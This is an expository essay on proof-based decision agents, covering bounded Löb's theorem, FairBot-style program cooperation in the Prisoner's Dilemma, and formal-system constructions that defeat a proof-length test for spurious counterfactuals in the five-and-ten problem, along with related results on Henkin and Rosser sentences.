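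One reader asked why step 2 has to search so much further than step 1, since a limit of L + 1 would already catch any spurious conditional whose proof first establishes A() ≠ a. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said that the faster growth was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to analyze. Another commenter replied that L + 1 would allow two conditionals with different payoffs to have proofs of almost the same length, such as L and L + 10. There would then be little reason to consider the shorter proof the natural one. Nesov described A as taking the first conditional it finds and using step 2 to "actively defend it against any close competition".

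The defense fails if the genuine proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. Slepnev thought somebody could probably construct such a universe, though he hadn't found one. He also accepted that the argument for each problem depends on how U is written and may fail for an equivalent program. He didn't mind this, because two programs that return the same value can still pose different decision problems.

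Like an agent with the original chicken rule, A is also hard to predict. Suppose a predictor fills the second box only if it finds a PA proof that A takes one box, and the proof must be well within A's length limit of 10ᴸ. The predictor finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. In Slepnev's version of this problem, the predictor has a stronger proof system than the agent, but he says A fails there too.

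### Bounded Löb's theorem

Whether an agent with a limit can fall into a Löbian trap depends on whether Löb's theorem still holds for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016) proves a version of the theorem for such proofs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He measures proof length in symbols, so □[n]φ below means that φ has a proof of at most n symbols.

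The theorem applies to a first-order proof system S, such as a suitable version of PA, that meets three conditions.

- S can represent every computable function.
- S can write a number k in about log k symbols. Binary notation does this, but the usual notation of PA does not, because it writes 5 as SSSSS0.
- S allows abbreviations, so a proof that uses a long expression many times only has to write it out once.

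The theorem also uses a function E such that if φ has a proof of n symbols, S can prove in at most E(n) symbols that such a proof exists. S must also prove this about itself, in the form □[n]φ → □[E(n)]□[n]φ, which is internal necessitation with proof lengths added.

Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that gives the length limit for each k. The limit has to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, meaning that it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c log k). The theorem is then:

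If S proves that □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

Critch expects E(n) to be at most proportional to n for practical proof checkers. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k, so f(k) = k is more than enough, but a constant limit is not enough.

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps count of the symbols. It uses two intermediate limits, g(k) and h(k), chosen so that g grows faster than log k, h grows faster than E(g(k)), and f grows faster than h. The condition on f makes this choice possible.

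1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(k) such that S proves ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k)) for all k. This is a single proof of fixed length.
2. To apply line 1 to a particular k, S only has to add a step that contains k. The resulting proof has at most some multiple of log k symbols.
3. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and that S can prove this fact in at most h(k) symbols. Joining these two proofs to the one from line 2 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k) + h(k) plus a multiple of log k.
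4. For large k, this total is less than f(k). So □[f(k)]p(k) holds, and the assumption of the theorem gives p(k).
5. If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, S can prove this fact in E(g(k)) symbols. For large k that is less than h(k), so the second supposition in line 3 follows from the first.
6. Therefore □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By line 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k).
7. Lines 1 to 6 form a single proof of ψ(k) for all large k, and its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k again takes only about log k symbols, which is less than g(k) once k is large enough. So □[g(k)]ψ(k) holds.
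8. Lines 6 and 7 give p(k).

One general proof covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the length of k written out. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that is 333 binary digits, so the proof is far shorter than the limit. Critch doesn't calculate k̂ for any particular system.

The theorem undermines the argument that a proof about A's choice has to be longer than A's search. For example, Demski and Garrabrant's simple agent for the five-and-ten problem takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. For a version that searches only proofs of up to k symbols, let p(k) be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If p(k) has a proof within the limit, the agent takes the five, and p(k) is true. S can prove this implication for all k, so the theorem gives a proof of p(k) for all sufficiently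 large k.

With a very small limit, this agent finds no proof and takes the ten, but with a large limit it finds the spurious proof and takes the five. Slepnev's 2010 agent instead needs a large limit to find the best action. Even if it finds a proof that the ten pays 0, it still takes the ten as long as it also finds the proof that the ten pays 10.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Critch developed the theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3.

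A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy with one extra comment in the code, or against the same algorithm in another programming language. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The original FairBot has no limit on proof length.

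FairBot cooperates when it plays itself, although mutual defection might also look possible. Its definition gives □C → C, where C is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", so by Löb's theorem PA proves C. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. They also prove mutual cooperation for two FairBots with different code, without assuming that the two act alike. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

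1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A, from the definitions of the two programs.
2. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
3. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA proves A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists.

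If PA is sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. An opponent therefore can't get 3, and the most it can get is 2, when both cooperate. Two FairBots are in a program equilibrium, where neither player could do better by submitting a different program. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this equilibrium using the FairBot with no limit on proof length.

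### What the limit does to cooperation

FairBotₖ is the version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what it does against itself, and he reports that none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both programs to defect. Neither seems able to cooperate until it proves that the other will, so both searches should reach the limit without finding a proof.

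A proof about the other program does not have to follow that program's search. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates. So S proves □[k]p(k) → p(k) for all k, which is the assumption of bounded Löb's theorem with f(k) = k. If E grows slowly enough, the theorem implies that the two programs cooperate for all k > k̂.

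When k is too small for any relevant proof, both programs defect. FairBotₖ then defects even against a program that always cooperates, because even the very short proof that this program cooperates is longer than k symbols. The theorem doesn't settle what happens between these very small values and k̂. For each k in that range, the two FairBots cooperate exactly when p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

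The two programs may also have different limits, m and n. A large difference causes a problem because a proof about the second program has to refer to its code, which contains n. If n takes 2,000 symbols to write and m is 1,000, even the statement that the second program cooperates is longer than the first program's limit.

Critch solves this by giving each program an extra allowance that depends on the length of its opponent's code. A program with limit k searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols against an opponent whose code has ℓ symbols. He proves that two programs with large enough limits m and n cooperate if each provably cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its extended limit, that its opponent cooperates. The programs don't have to be FairBots or have similar code.

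The allowance has to satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f grows faster than E(c log k) for every c but more slowly than k. If E is proportional to n, f can be (log k)², with logarithms to base 2, so any increasing G with G(ℓ) > 6ℓ² works. Against an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code, the program would have to search for proofs up to a little over six million symbols longer than its own limit. Without an allowance, the same counting seems to work as long as neither limit is exponentially larger than the other.

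A proof of six million symbols is short by the standards of these arguments, but checking every string of that length is infeasible. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even versions with a limit on proof length might need intractably long computations. They also point out that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

Critch sees the result as another challenge to causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, causal reasoning favors printing "defect", even though no program can get the payoff of 3 against FairBot.

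### Changing the proof system

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues observe that it is enough for the two systems to share a core for which Löb's theorem holds, provided that both systems prove every theorem of the core and the core can prove that they do. The two systems may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is consistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent".

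However, the second of those FairBots cooperates with a program that defects, because of its false axiom. The program's rule is to cooperate exactly when PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the program defects, but FairBot's system proves that it cooperates.

Other programs depend more on the choice of system. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test to avoid this. It cooperates only if both PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA plus "PA is consistent" proves that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

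The second test needs the stronger system. PrudentBot defects against the program that always defects because there is no proof that this program cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate with itself.

Bounded Löb's theorem has a similar tolerance for changes in proof length. For FairBotₖ, k has to grow faster than E(c log k) for every c. It does if E(n) is n² or any other power of n, because a power of log k grows more slowly than k. The change may raise k̂, but the programs still cooperate when k is above k̂. If E(n) is 2ⁿ, then E(c log₂ k) is kᶜ, which grows faster than k when c is more than 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees cooperation.

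The result still holds after such changes because it concerns what happens as k grows, and because FairBotₖ needs only one proof of one sentence within the limit, so it never compares proofs. If an agent instead acts on the shorter of two proofs, changing the proof system can reverse its choice by lengthening one proof more than the other, and a larger limit won't restore the original choice.

Slepnev had come across this difficulty in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, while discussing whether programs could cooperate without searching through all the proofs. If one program can stop early, its opponent has to prove that it will find a particular proof before it stops, which is harder than proving that it will find one at all. An agent that maximizes its payoff creates a similar problem. It will cooperate if it proves that cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields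 2, but to prove that it will cooperate, its opponent also has to rule out a proof that defecting yields 42.

For any particular k, whether two FairBots cooperate can still depend on the proof system. If every proof had to begin with a million meaningless symbols, two FairBots with a limit of 900,000 symbols would find no proofs and defect. With a large enough limit, they would still cooperate.

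## A proof-length test and a formal system altered to defeat it

An agent that uses proof length to tell genuine conditionals from spurious ones is vulnerable to small changes in the proof system, unlike a FairBot.

AlephNeil proposed a proof-length test in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (collected on LessWrong under *All of AlephNeil's Comments + Replies*). Slepnev had written that nobody could say exactly what makes a counterfactual "silly" rather than "serious". AlephNeil suggested that "if P then Q" is silly when the shortest way to prove it is to prove not-P, or to prove Q, and deduce the conditional from that. More precisely, the conditional is silly if there is a proof of not-P, or a proof of Q, that is "strictly shorter than the shortest proof" of the conditional, and it passes the test otherwise.

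### Why the test looks promising

In the five-and-ten problem, "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" follows from a few lines of U's code. Proving A() ≠ 10 requires reasoning about A, a much more complicated program, so the genuine conditional should pass the proof-length test.

Suppose a proof in PA derives "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" from A() ≠ 10. It contains the whole proof of A() ≠ 10 plus at least one more line. If the conditional has no shorter proof, it fails the proof-length test. The usual Löbian argument that A takes the five then breaks down, because it needs A to record 0 for the ten based on this kind of proof.

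An ordinary program can also carry out the test. Only finitely many strings of symbols are shorter than a given proof, so the agent can check them all. The agent doesn't need an oracle or any knowledge of where its copies are in U.

The half of the test that concerns Q seems too strict. If U returns 5 whatever the agent does, "U() = 5" probably has a shorter proof than "if A() = 10 then U() = 5", so the test rejects a good conditional. Another commenter thought that an unconditional proof of what the world does was harmless. The traps below would still work without this half of the test.

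The other half has a more serious weakness. It assumes that a spurious conditional comes from an earlier proof that the agent doesn't take the action, but one can prove the conditional directly with Löb's theorem. Combining the spurious conditional with the genuine one then proves A() ≠ 10, and this proof is longer than the proof of the spurious conditional. Unless A() ≠ 10 has some shorter proof, the test doesn't detect the spurious conditional.

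### Slepnev's reply

Slepnev answered that people had already proposed the idea on a mailing list, and that he could make it fall into "nasty Loebian traps" by "maliciously tweaking the formal system" so that some proofs became longer than others. He concluded that any proof that such an agent behaves correctly, for example that it takes one box, must rely on "the intimate details of the proof enumeration order", which nobody knew how to talk about formally.

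The thread contains two criteria that ignore proof length, so this kind of tampering would not defeat them. AlephNeil also suggested that a conditional is serious if one can prove it without knowing anything about A, as with the genuine conditionals of Newcomb's problem. This requires separating A from the rest of U, which the agent can't be expected to do in advance. Slepnev's oracle agent doesn't need this separation. If someone scrambles the code of U and PA can prove the scrambled version equivalent to the original, the agent can use that proof and still take one box.

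Another commenter made the second suggestion, which applies when P and Q depend on some variable x and "if P then Q" holds for every x. It counts the conditional as silly if P is false for every x or Q is true for every x. If x is a source of randomness that gives the agent a small chance of taking each action, then the agent takes each action for at least one value of x.

Slepnev objected, as he later did to Dmytry, that the copies' randomness would have to be correlated. A calculation for Newcomb's problem supports his objection. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and the prediction and the actual choice each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being random. A random choice takes one box half the time, so when the agent takes one box, the prediction matches only once in 2,000 times. On average, taking one box therefore looks worth 500, while taking both looks worth 1,500.

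Slepnev didn't say how he would alter the formal system, and the rest of the thread has no example. The two examples below are reconstructions, and he may have had something else in mind. Both use the same kind of agent, A, in the five-and-ten problem. For each action, A keeps the conditional with the shortest proof among those that pass the test. It then takes the action with the higher payoff.

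### Two planted axioms

In the first construction, the length of a proof is its number of lines. PA has infinitely many axioms and so infinitely many one-line proofs, and if A searched those first, it would never get past them. Instead, A collects all proofs of up to some fixed number of symbols and ranks them by number of lines, so it always halts.

Let S be PA with two additional axioms:

- if A() = 5 then U() = 5
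- if A() = 10 then U() = 0

A searches for proofs in S, and the axioms of S refer to A. The recursion theorem allows this circular definition. A only checks whether strings of symbols are correct proofs in S, so its behavior doesn't depend on whether the axioms are true.

1. Each new axiom is a one-line proof of itself. The limit on symbols is large enough for A to find both.
2. No proof has fewer than one line. So no proof of A() ≠ 5, A() ≠ 10, U() = 5 or U() = 0 is strictly shorter, and both new axioms pass the test.
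3. No other action conditional is an axiom, so every rival needs at least two lines. A keeps 5 for the five and 0 for the ten.
4. A takes the five, and U pays 5.

The first axiom is true because taking the five yields 5. The second is vacuously true because A doesn't take the ten. S is therefore sound.

PA already proves both axioms. The first follows from U's code. A is a program that halts, so PA proves every conditional that assumes A takes the action it doesn't take, including the second axiom. PA and S therefore have the same theorems. S differs only in having one-line proofs of the two axioms, which take longer to prove in PA.

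One could instead add the axioms "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and "if A() = 5 then U() = 0". By the same reasoning, the resulting agent takes the ten. Its code differs from the first agent's only in the list of axioms, and its system also has exactly the theorems of PA. So the choice of an agent that uses the test depends on more than what is provable.

The planted payoff for the ten could be anything below 5, and the real payoff could be a million instead of 10. But a planted payoff of 7 wouldn't work, because A would take the ten and get 10, which would make the axiom false.

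Replacing the second axiom with A() ≠ 10 creates a simpler trap. This sentence now has a one-line proof, while every conditional about the ten needs at least two lines, so all of those conditionals fail the test, including the genuine one. If A chooses only among the actions for which it has kept a conditional, it takes the five, and A() ≠ 10 is true. An agent without the test would do better here if it found the genuine proof first.

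These traps don't need Löb's theorem, because the list of axioms already provides the proof. The tampering is easy to spot, since the new axioms are about A and U. Slepnev wrote about making some proofs longer, which doesn't require new axioms.

### Padding the rival proofs

The second construction changes only what counts as a proof. It measures proof length in symbols, as Critch's version of bounded Löb's theorem does. His theorem covers a statement p(k) for each number k, so the construction needs a five-and-ten problem for each k. The agents Aₖ and universes Uₖ differ only in the number k written in their code.

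For each k, certain sentences require padding:

- Every conditional about what Aₖ's actions pay, except "if Aₖ() = 5 then Uₖ() = 5" and "if Aₖ() = 10 then Uₖ() = 0". The genuine conditional for the ten therefore requires padding.
- Aₖ() ≠ 5 and Aₖ() ≠ 10.
- Uₖ() = u, for every payoff u.

A proof that ends in one of these sentences counts only if it begins with k dummy lines, such as 0 = 0. Every other proof counts as before, and the sentences can appear in the middle of a proof without the dummy lines.

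Anyone can add or remove dummy lines in a proof, so the padded system has the same theorems as PA. But each dummy line has at least one symbol, so every proof of a sentence on the list has at least k symbols.

Let p(k) be the spurious conditional "if Aₖ() = 10 then Uₖ() = 0". PA can prove that if p(k) has a proof shorter than k symbols, then p(k) is true.

1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of fewer than k symbols.
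2. Every other conditional about the ten requires padding, so p(k) has the shortest proof of any of them.
3. Aₖ() ≠ 10 and Uₖ() = 0 also require padding, so neither has a shorter proof than p(k). The conditional p(k) passes, and Aₖ records 0 for the ten.
4. "If Aₖ() = 5 then Uₖ() = 5" follows from the code of Uₖ. Its proof has to include the number k, which takes about log k symbols, so for large k the proof is shorter than k. Its rivals require padding, and so do Aₖ() ≠ 5 and Uₖ() = 5. Aₖ therefore records 5 for the five.
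5. Aₖ takes the five, which makes p(k) vacuously true.

Step 2 shows that one claim has a shorter proof than its rivals. In the thread under cousin_it's example, gRR was unable to show this. In the padded system it follows directly from the definition of a proof, and PA doesn't have to assume its own consistency.

The argument is the same for every k above some starting point, so a single general proof covers all of them. This proof satisfies the assumption of bounded Löb's theorem, so the system proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The length of the proof of p(k) grows only like log k, so for large k it is shorter than k symbols, and Aₖ finds it and takes the five.

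This relies on the theorem still holding in the padded system. Critch's three conditions on the system concern what it proves and how individual lines are written. Padding changes neither, so a version of PA that meets the conditions still meets them when padded.

The theorem also requires that E, an upper bound on the number of symbols the system needs to verify its own proofs, doesn't grow too fast. In the padded system, checking a proof also means reading its last line and counting the dummy lines. The dummy lines are already part of the n symbols, so this adds only a moderate amount of work. The check yields a sentence of the form "φ has a proof of at most n symbols", which isn't on the list, so its own proof needs no padding.

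Short proofs of X and "if X then Y" normally give a short proof of Y, but not if Y requires padding. Critch's argument combines proofs in this way several times, but only to prove p(k) and the intermediate self-referential sentence ψ(k), as well as statements about these two sentences and their proofs. None of these requires padding, so the argument still works.

### An oracle agent in the altered systems

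Padding doesn't change which sentences have proofs, so it has no effect on Nesov and Slepnev's three-step oracle agent, here called B, which takes the ten.

Planted axioms affect B in the opposite way from how they affect A. Let T be PA plus the axiom "if B() = 10 then U() = 0". U's code implies that if B() = 10 then U() = 10, so T proves B() ≠ 10. Because of this proof, the chicken rule makes B take the ten. B gets 10, so the planted axiom is false.

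The result is the same whichever action B checks first. If B checks the ten first, it takes the ten immediately. If B checks the five first, it takes the five only if T proves B() ≠ 5. Suppose T does prove this.

1. PA can verify that T has such a proof, and that B responds to it by taking the five. So PA proves B() = 5.
2. PA then also proves B() ≠ 10, and so proves the planted axiom. T therefore proves nothing that PA doesn't.
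3. But T proves B() ≠ 5, so PA proves it as well and is inconsistent.

PA is consistent, so T doesn't prove B() ≠ 5. B moves on to the ten and takes it.

B is still vulnerable to tampering. If the planted axiom is "if B() = 5 then U() = 0", the system proves B() ≠ 5, and B takes the five. Every planted pair of axioms in the table assigns a payoff to each action.

| Change to PA | Agent A, which uses the test | Agent B, with an oracle and the chicken rule |
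|---|---|---|
| Axioms: the five pays 5, the ten pays 0 | takes the five; the axioms are true | takes the ten; the second axiom is false |
| Axioms: the five pays 0, the ten pays 10 | takes the ten; the axioms are true | takes the five; the first axiom is false |
| Padding in favour of "the ten pays 0" | takes the five when k is large | takes the ten |

Someone can mislead B only by giving it a false axiom, so B's designer can prevent this by using a sound system. A sound system doesn't protect A, because the axioms that mislead it are theorems of PA.

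### Fixing one standard system

A natural reply is that A should use plain PA. Nobody would call a system standard if it had special axioms about A or required dummy lines before certain conclusions.

This excludes both constructions but doesn't determine how long proofs are. "PA" usually refers to a set of axioms, and logicians write proofs from those axioms in several formats with different rules. The result of AlephNeil's test can depend on a difference of one line.

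For example, suppose that assuming A() = 10 leads to a line X and another line not-X. Some formats require a separate line stating "X and not-X" before one can conclude A() ≠ 10, so the refutation takes two more lines. Proving the spurious conditional "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" also takes two more lines, one to deduce U() = 0 from X and not-X and one to conclude the conditional. If these are the shortest proofs, they have the same length, and the spurious conditional passes the test. In a format that allows one to conclude A() ≠ 10 directly from X and not-X, the refutation is one line shorter and the conditional fails.

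A designer could choose a format in which this doesn't happen, but would still have to show that the agent behaves correctly in that format, which was the second part of Slepnev's reply. Suppose that the genuine conditional for the ten has a proof of 200 symbols in an alphabet of 50. To show that A keeps it, the designer would have to rule out any shorter proof of A() ≠ 10 or of a rival that passes. There are more than 10³³⁰ shorter strings, and no general method for ruling them all out at once. A change of format could invalidate even a successful result, whereas the proof that B takes the ten holds in every format and requires only that PA is sound.

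Even if the formal system is fixed as PA, the universe U can still vary, and a long computation in U can make the genuine proof longer.

The test fails in some universes whatever the format. In the modal UDT example, PA proves the misleading conditional "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0". PA doesn't prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, because that would amount to proving PA's consistency. It also doesn't prove that the payoff is 0, because the payoff is actually 5. The conditional passes because the test has no proof of not-P or of Q to compare it with.

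*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a similar pair of sentences, φ and ψ, in plain PA. PA proves "if φ then ψ" and doesn't prove "if φ then not-ψ", although ψ intuitively wouldn't follow from φ. So PA doesn't prove not-φ, since not-φ would imply both conditionals. The test therefore can't reject the misleading conditional as vacuous.

### Demanding a large gap

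The other reply is to accept a conditional "if P then Q" only if any proof of not-P, or of Q, is much longer than the proof of the conditional. A difference of a line or two between formats would then hardly matter. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, a later proposal, also relies on one proof being much shorter than another.

Suppose a conditional "if P then Q" with a proof of length L passes only if neither not-P nor Q has a proof shorter than 10ᴸ. Whether this test stops the planted axioms depends on how one measures length. The planted and genuine conditionals give different payoffs for the ten, so a few more lines prove A() ≠ 10, and the whole proof is only slightly longer than the genuine conditional's.

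If length is the number of symbols, even a very compact conditional has about a dozen, so it passes the test only if A() ≠ 10 has no proof shorter than 10¹² symbols. In a simple universe, a much shorter proof exists. Both the planted conditional and the genuine one therefore fail, and the agent has no usable conditional about taking the ten. This is better than a wrong answer, but an agent that ignores actions without a usable conditional will still take the five.

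If length is the number of lines, the planted axiom has length 1, and it passes as long as A() ≠ 10 has no proof shorter than ten lines. Suppose the genuine conditional takes fifty lines to prove. Then A() ≠ 10 has a proof of a little over fifty lines, and presumably none shorter than ten, so the planted conditional passes. The larger gap helps the wrong conditional here, because the genuine one would pass only if A() ≠ 10 had no proof shorter than 10⁵⁰ lines, and it therefore fails.

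Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* also uses a gap of this size, but to limit its second search, which looks for a proof that the agent won't take some action. With the planted axioms, the agent finds the short proof of A() ≠ 10 and takes the ten, which makes the planted axiom false, as B's choice did.

If the listed sentences for Aₖ require 10ᵏ dummy lines instead of k, the extra padding defeats both the stricter test and Slepnev's agent. When p(k) has a proof of L symbols and L is less than k, no proof of Aₖ() ≠ 10 or Uₖ() = 0 is shorter than 10ᴸ symbols, so p(k) passes the stricter test. The argument from bounded Löb's theorem works as before because the length of the spurious proof is still about log k.

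Slepnev's agent does no better. When both of the conditionals it finds have proofs shorter than k symbols, its second search covers only proofs shorter than 10ᵏ symbols, so it never reaches a padded proof of Aₖ() ≠ 5 or Aₖ() ≠ 10 and takes the five. Slepnev had expected an exponentially longer genuine proof to cause this failure, and the padded system causes it in a very simple universe.

The padding can outgrow 10ᴸ only because the person who alters the system knows how large a gap the test requires. If the agent's designer fixes a standard system first and then chooses the gap, nobody can add padding in response, so the two replies are stronger together than separately. But the misleading conditional about modal UDT still passes, however large the required gap, because the sentences that would disqualify it are not provable in PA.

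## Proof order and proof length in mathematical logic

Logicians had studied for decades how provability depends on the presentation of a formal system before anyone built agents that rely on proof search. Their work shows which facts remain true when the presentation changes, and some of the theorems apply directly to agents.

### Henkin's question

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or independent. (An independent sentence is one that the system neither proves nor refutes.) The five-and-ten problem contains such a sentence. Take a cut-down version of Demski and Garrabrant's simple agent, with a provability oracle instead of a time limit. It looks for a proof of one sentence, P:

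if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0.

A takes the five if P has a proof, and otherwise takes the ten. As before, taking the five makes P true. Taking the ten makes the second half of P false, because U pays 10. PA therefore proves P ↔ □P, so whether A takes the five is Henkin's question about P. Both answers look coherent at first, since P is true if it has a proof and false if it has none.

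Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula one uses to express provability. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, set out his condition. A formula B(x) expresses provability in PA if, for every number n, PA proves B(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem of PA. They illustrate his answer with two simple formulas that Henkin suggested:

- B₁(x) is "x = q, or x is the code of a provable sentence", where q is the code of B₁(q).
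- B₂(x) is "x ≠ q, and x is the code of a provable sentence", where q is the code of B₂(q).

PA proves B₁(q) because q = q, and it refutes B₂(q) for the same reason. Both formulas still meet Kreisel's condition, because the sentence that B₁ adds to the theorems is already provable in PA, and the sentence that B₂ leaves out is refutable in PA.

The same trick works for the agent. If A ignores every proof of P, it takes the ten, so P is false and has no proof. A therefore still recognizes exactly the theorems of PA as provable, yet it escapes the trap.

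In a 1954 review, Henkin objected to Kreisel's examples, arguing that "provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the same sentences satisfy both. He wanted an answer for the standard formula, which asserts that a proof exists. Halbach and Visser add that Kreisel's result depends on how one constructs the self-referential sentence. The usual diagonal construction gives a provable sentence when applied to B₂, but they report another formula for which it gives a refutable one.

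*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb 1955) settled the standard case without defining what it means for a formula to express provability. Löb proved his theorem from the derivability conditions, which the standard formula meets. If PA proves P ↔ □P, then it proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent with the ordinary oracle takes the five. Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The referee who suggested the general theorem was Henkin, as he later confirmed to Visser.

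B₂ does not satisfy distributivity. In a model of PA where "PA is inconsistent" is true, every sentence counts as provable in the standard sense. In such a model, B₂ holds of 0 = 0 and of "if 0 = 0 then B₂(q)", but not of B₂(q).

Löb's conditions are enough to prove his theorem, so the theorem still holds after any change of proof format that preserves them. They don't define provability, though, since even the formula x = x meets them. Kurahashi, in *The provability logic of all provability predicates*, shows that if these conditions are not assumed, the only modal principles valid for every provability predicate are those of ordinary propositional logic with the rule of necessitation.

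### Rosser sentences and the order of proofs

Gödel's original undecidable sentence was "I am not provable". If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove this sentence, but showing that it doesn't refute the sentence either takes a stronger assumption. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a sentence R for which consistency is enough:

for every proof of R there is a smaller proof of not-R.

"Smaller" refers to the code numbers of the proofs, which give their positions in a list of all proofs. People often say "shorter" instead, but a proof with a smaller code doesn't always have fewer lines.

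1. Suppose PA proves R, and the proof has code p. If PA is consistent, there is no proof of not-R at all, so there is none below p. PA can verify this by checking finitely many numbers. It then proves that R has a proof with no smaller proof of not-R, which is exactly what not-R asserts. So PA also proves not-R and is inconsistent.
2. Suppose PA proves not-R, and the proof has code p. If PA is consistent, no number up to p codes a proof of R, and PA can verify this too. It then proves that any proof of R comes after p, and so has a smaller proof of not-R before it. This is what R asserts, so PA also proves R and is inconsistent.

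David Guaspari and Robert Solovay introduced a notation for comparing proofs by size in 1979. In this notation, □X ≺ □Y stands for "X has a proof smaller than any proof of Y" (Sasaki and Ohama, 2003, *The provability logic R− introduced by Guaspari and Solovay*). A Rosser sentence R is equivalent to ¬(□R ≺ □¬R).

An agent that acts on whichever of two proofs it finds first has the same form. Suppose X and Y are rival claims about the best action, and the agent takes the five exactly when it finds a proof of X before a proof of Y. Then "the agent takes the five" is equivalent to □X ≺ □Y.

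For some agents, a sentence about their own action is exactly a Rosser sentence. Let C be an agent that takes the ten if a proof of "C takes the five" comes before any proof of its negation, and otherwise takes the five. This is a one-sided chicken rule with a built-in search order, and it makes "C takes the five" a Rosser sentence. If PA is consistent, C takes the five, and PA can neither prove nor refute that it does.

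### Are all Rosser sentences equivalent?

Every sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to "PA is consistent", so Gödel's construction gives only one sentence up to provable equivalence. Guaspari and Solovay asked whether Rosser's construction also gives only one. They found that the answer depends on the proof predicate, the formula that specifies which numbers code proofs of which sentences.

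Aguilera (2021) summarizes the theorem in *881*, a message to a logic mailing list. Two provability predicates can both pick out exactly the theorems of PA and satisfy distributivity and a strong form of internal necessitation, yet differ in their Rosser sentences. PA proves that all the Rosser sentences of the first predicate are equivalent, but does not prove this for the second. Löb's conditions therefore settle Henkin's question but not whether all Rosser sentences are provably equivalent.

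Suppose that C and a second agent with different code follow the same rule and search in the same order. Both take the five, but an agent playing against them might need a proof in PA that they act alike. The theorem implies that PA always has such a proof with the first predicate, but that with the second, PA can't prove some pair of Rosser sentences equivalent. It doesn't show that any two agents someone would write correspond to such a pair.

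Fixing the standard proof predicate may not avoid the problem. Aguilera wrote that, as far as he knew, the question was still open for the predicate Gödel used. In *Rosser sentences*, an earlier message to the same list, Solovay said that his paper with Guaspari shed no light on "natural" Rosser sentences, and that he had no idea how to define "natural". He gave PA with the exact syntax, proofs and coding of Stephen Kleene's textbook as an example of a case logicians hadn't settled.

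Kreisel hoped for a missing condition that would settle the matter, as Löb's conditions had settled Henkin's question. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, reports that most specialists disagree with Kreisel.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for Rosser provability

An agent might try to protect itself by accepting a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation comes first. A sentence S is Rosser-provable, written □ᴿS, if □S ≺ □¬S. Since PA is consistent, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the theorems of PA.

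However, PA proves more about □ᴿ than about □. A proof of "not 0 = 1" appears at a definite position in the list, and PA proves that no proof of 0 = 1 comes earlier. So PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable, which gives □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem held for □ᴿ, PA would prove 0 = 1.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem must fail at some step for Rosser predicates. Kurahashi (2019) explains in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that no Rosser predicate satisfies both distributivity and internal necessitation. Some satisfy only distributivity, some only internal necessitation, and some neither, so the step that fails depends on the predicate.

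Kurahashi's definition requires every proof predicate to agree with Gödel's on all the ordinary natural numbers, so every actual proof keeps its position in the list. The predicates differ only in models of PA that contain extra "numbers", where PA may appear to be inconsistent. Two agents could therefore search the same proofs in the same order, and PA could still prove different things about each agent. Similarly, the order of checks under the chicken rule mattered only in the inconsistent case.

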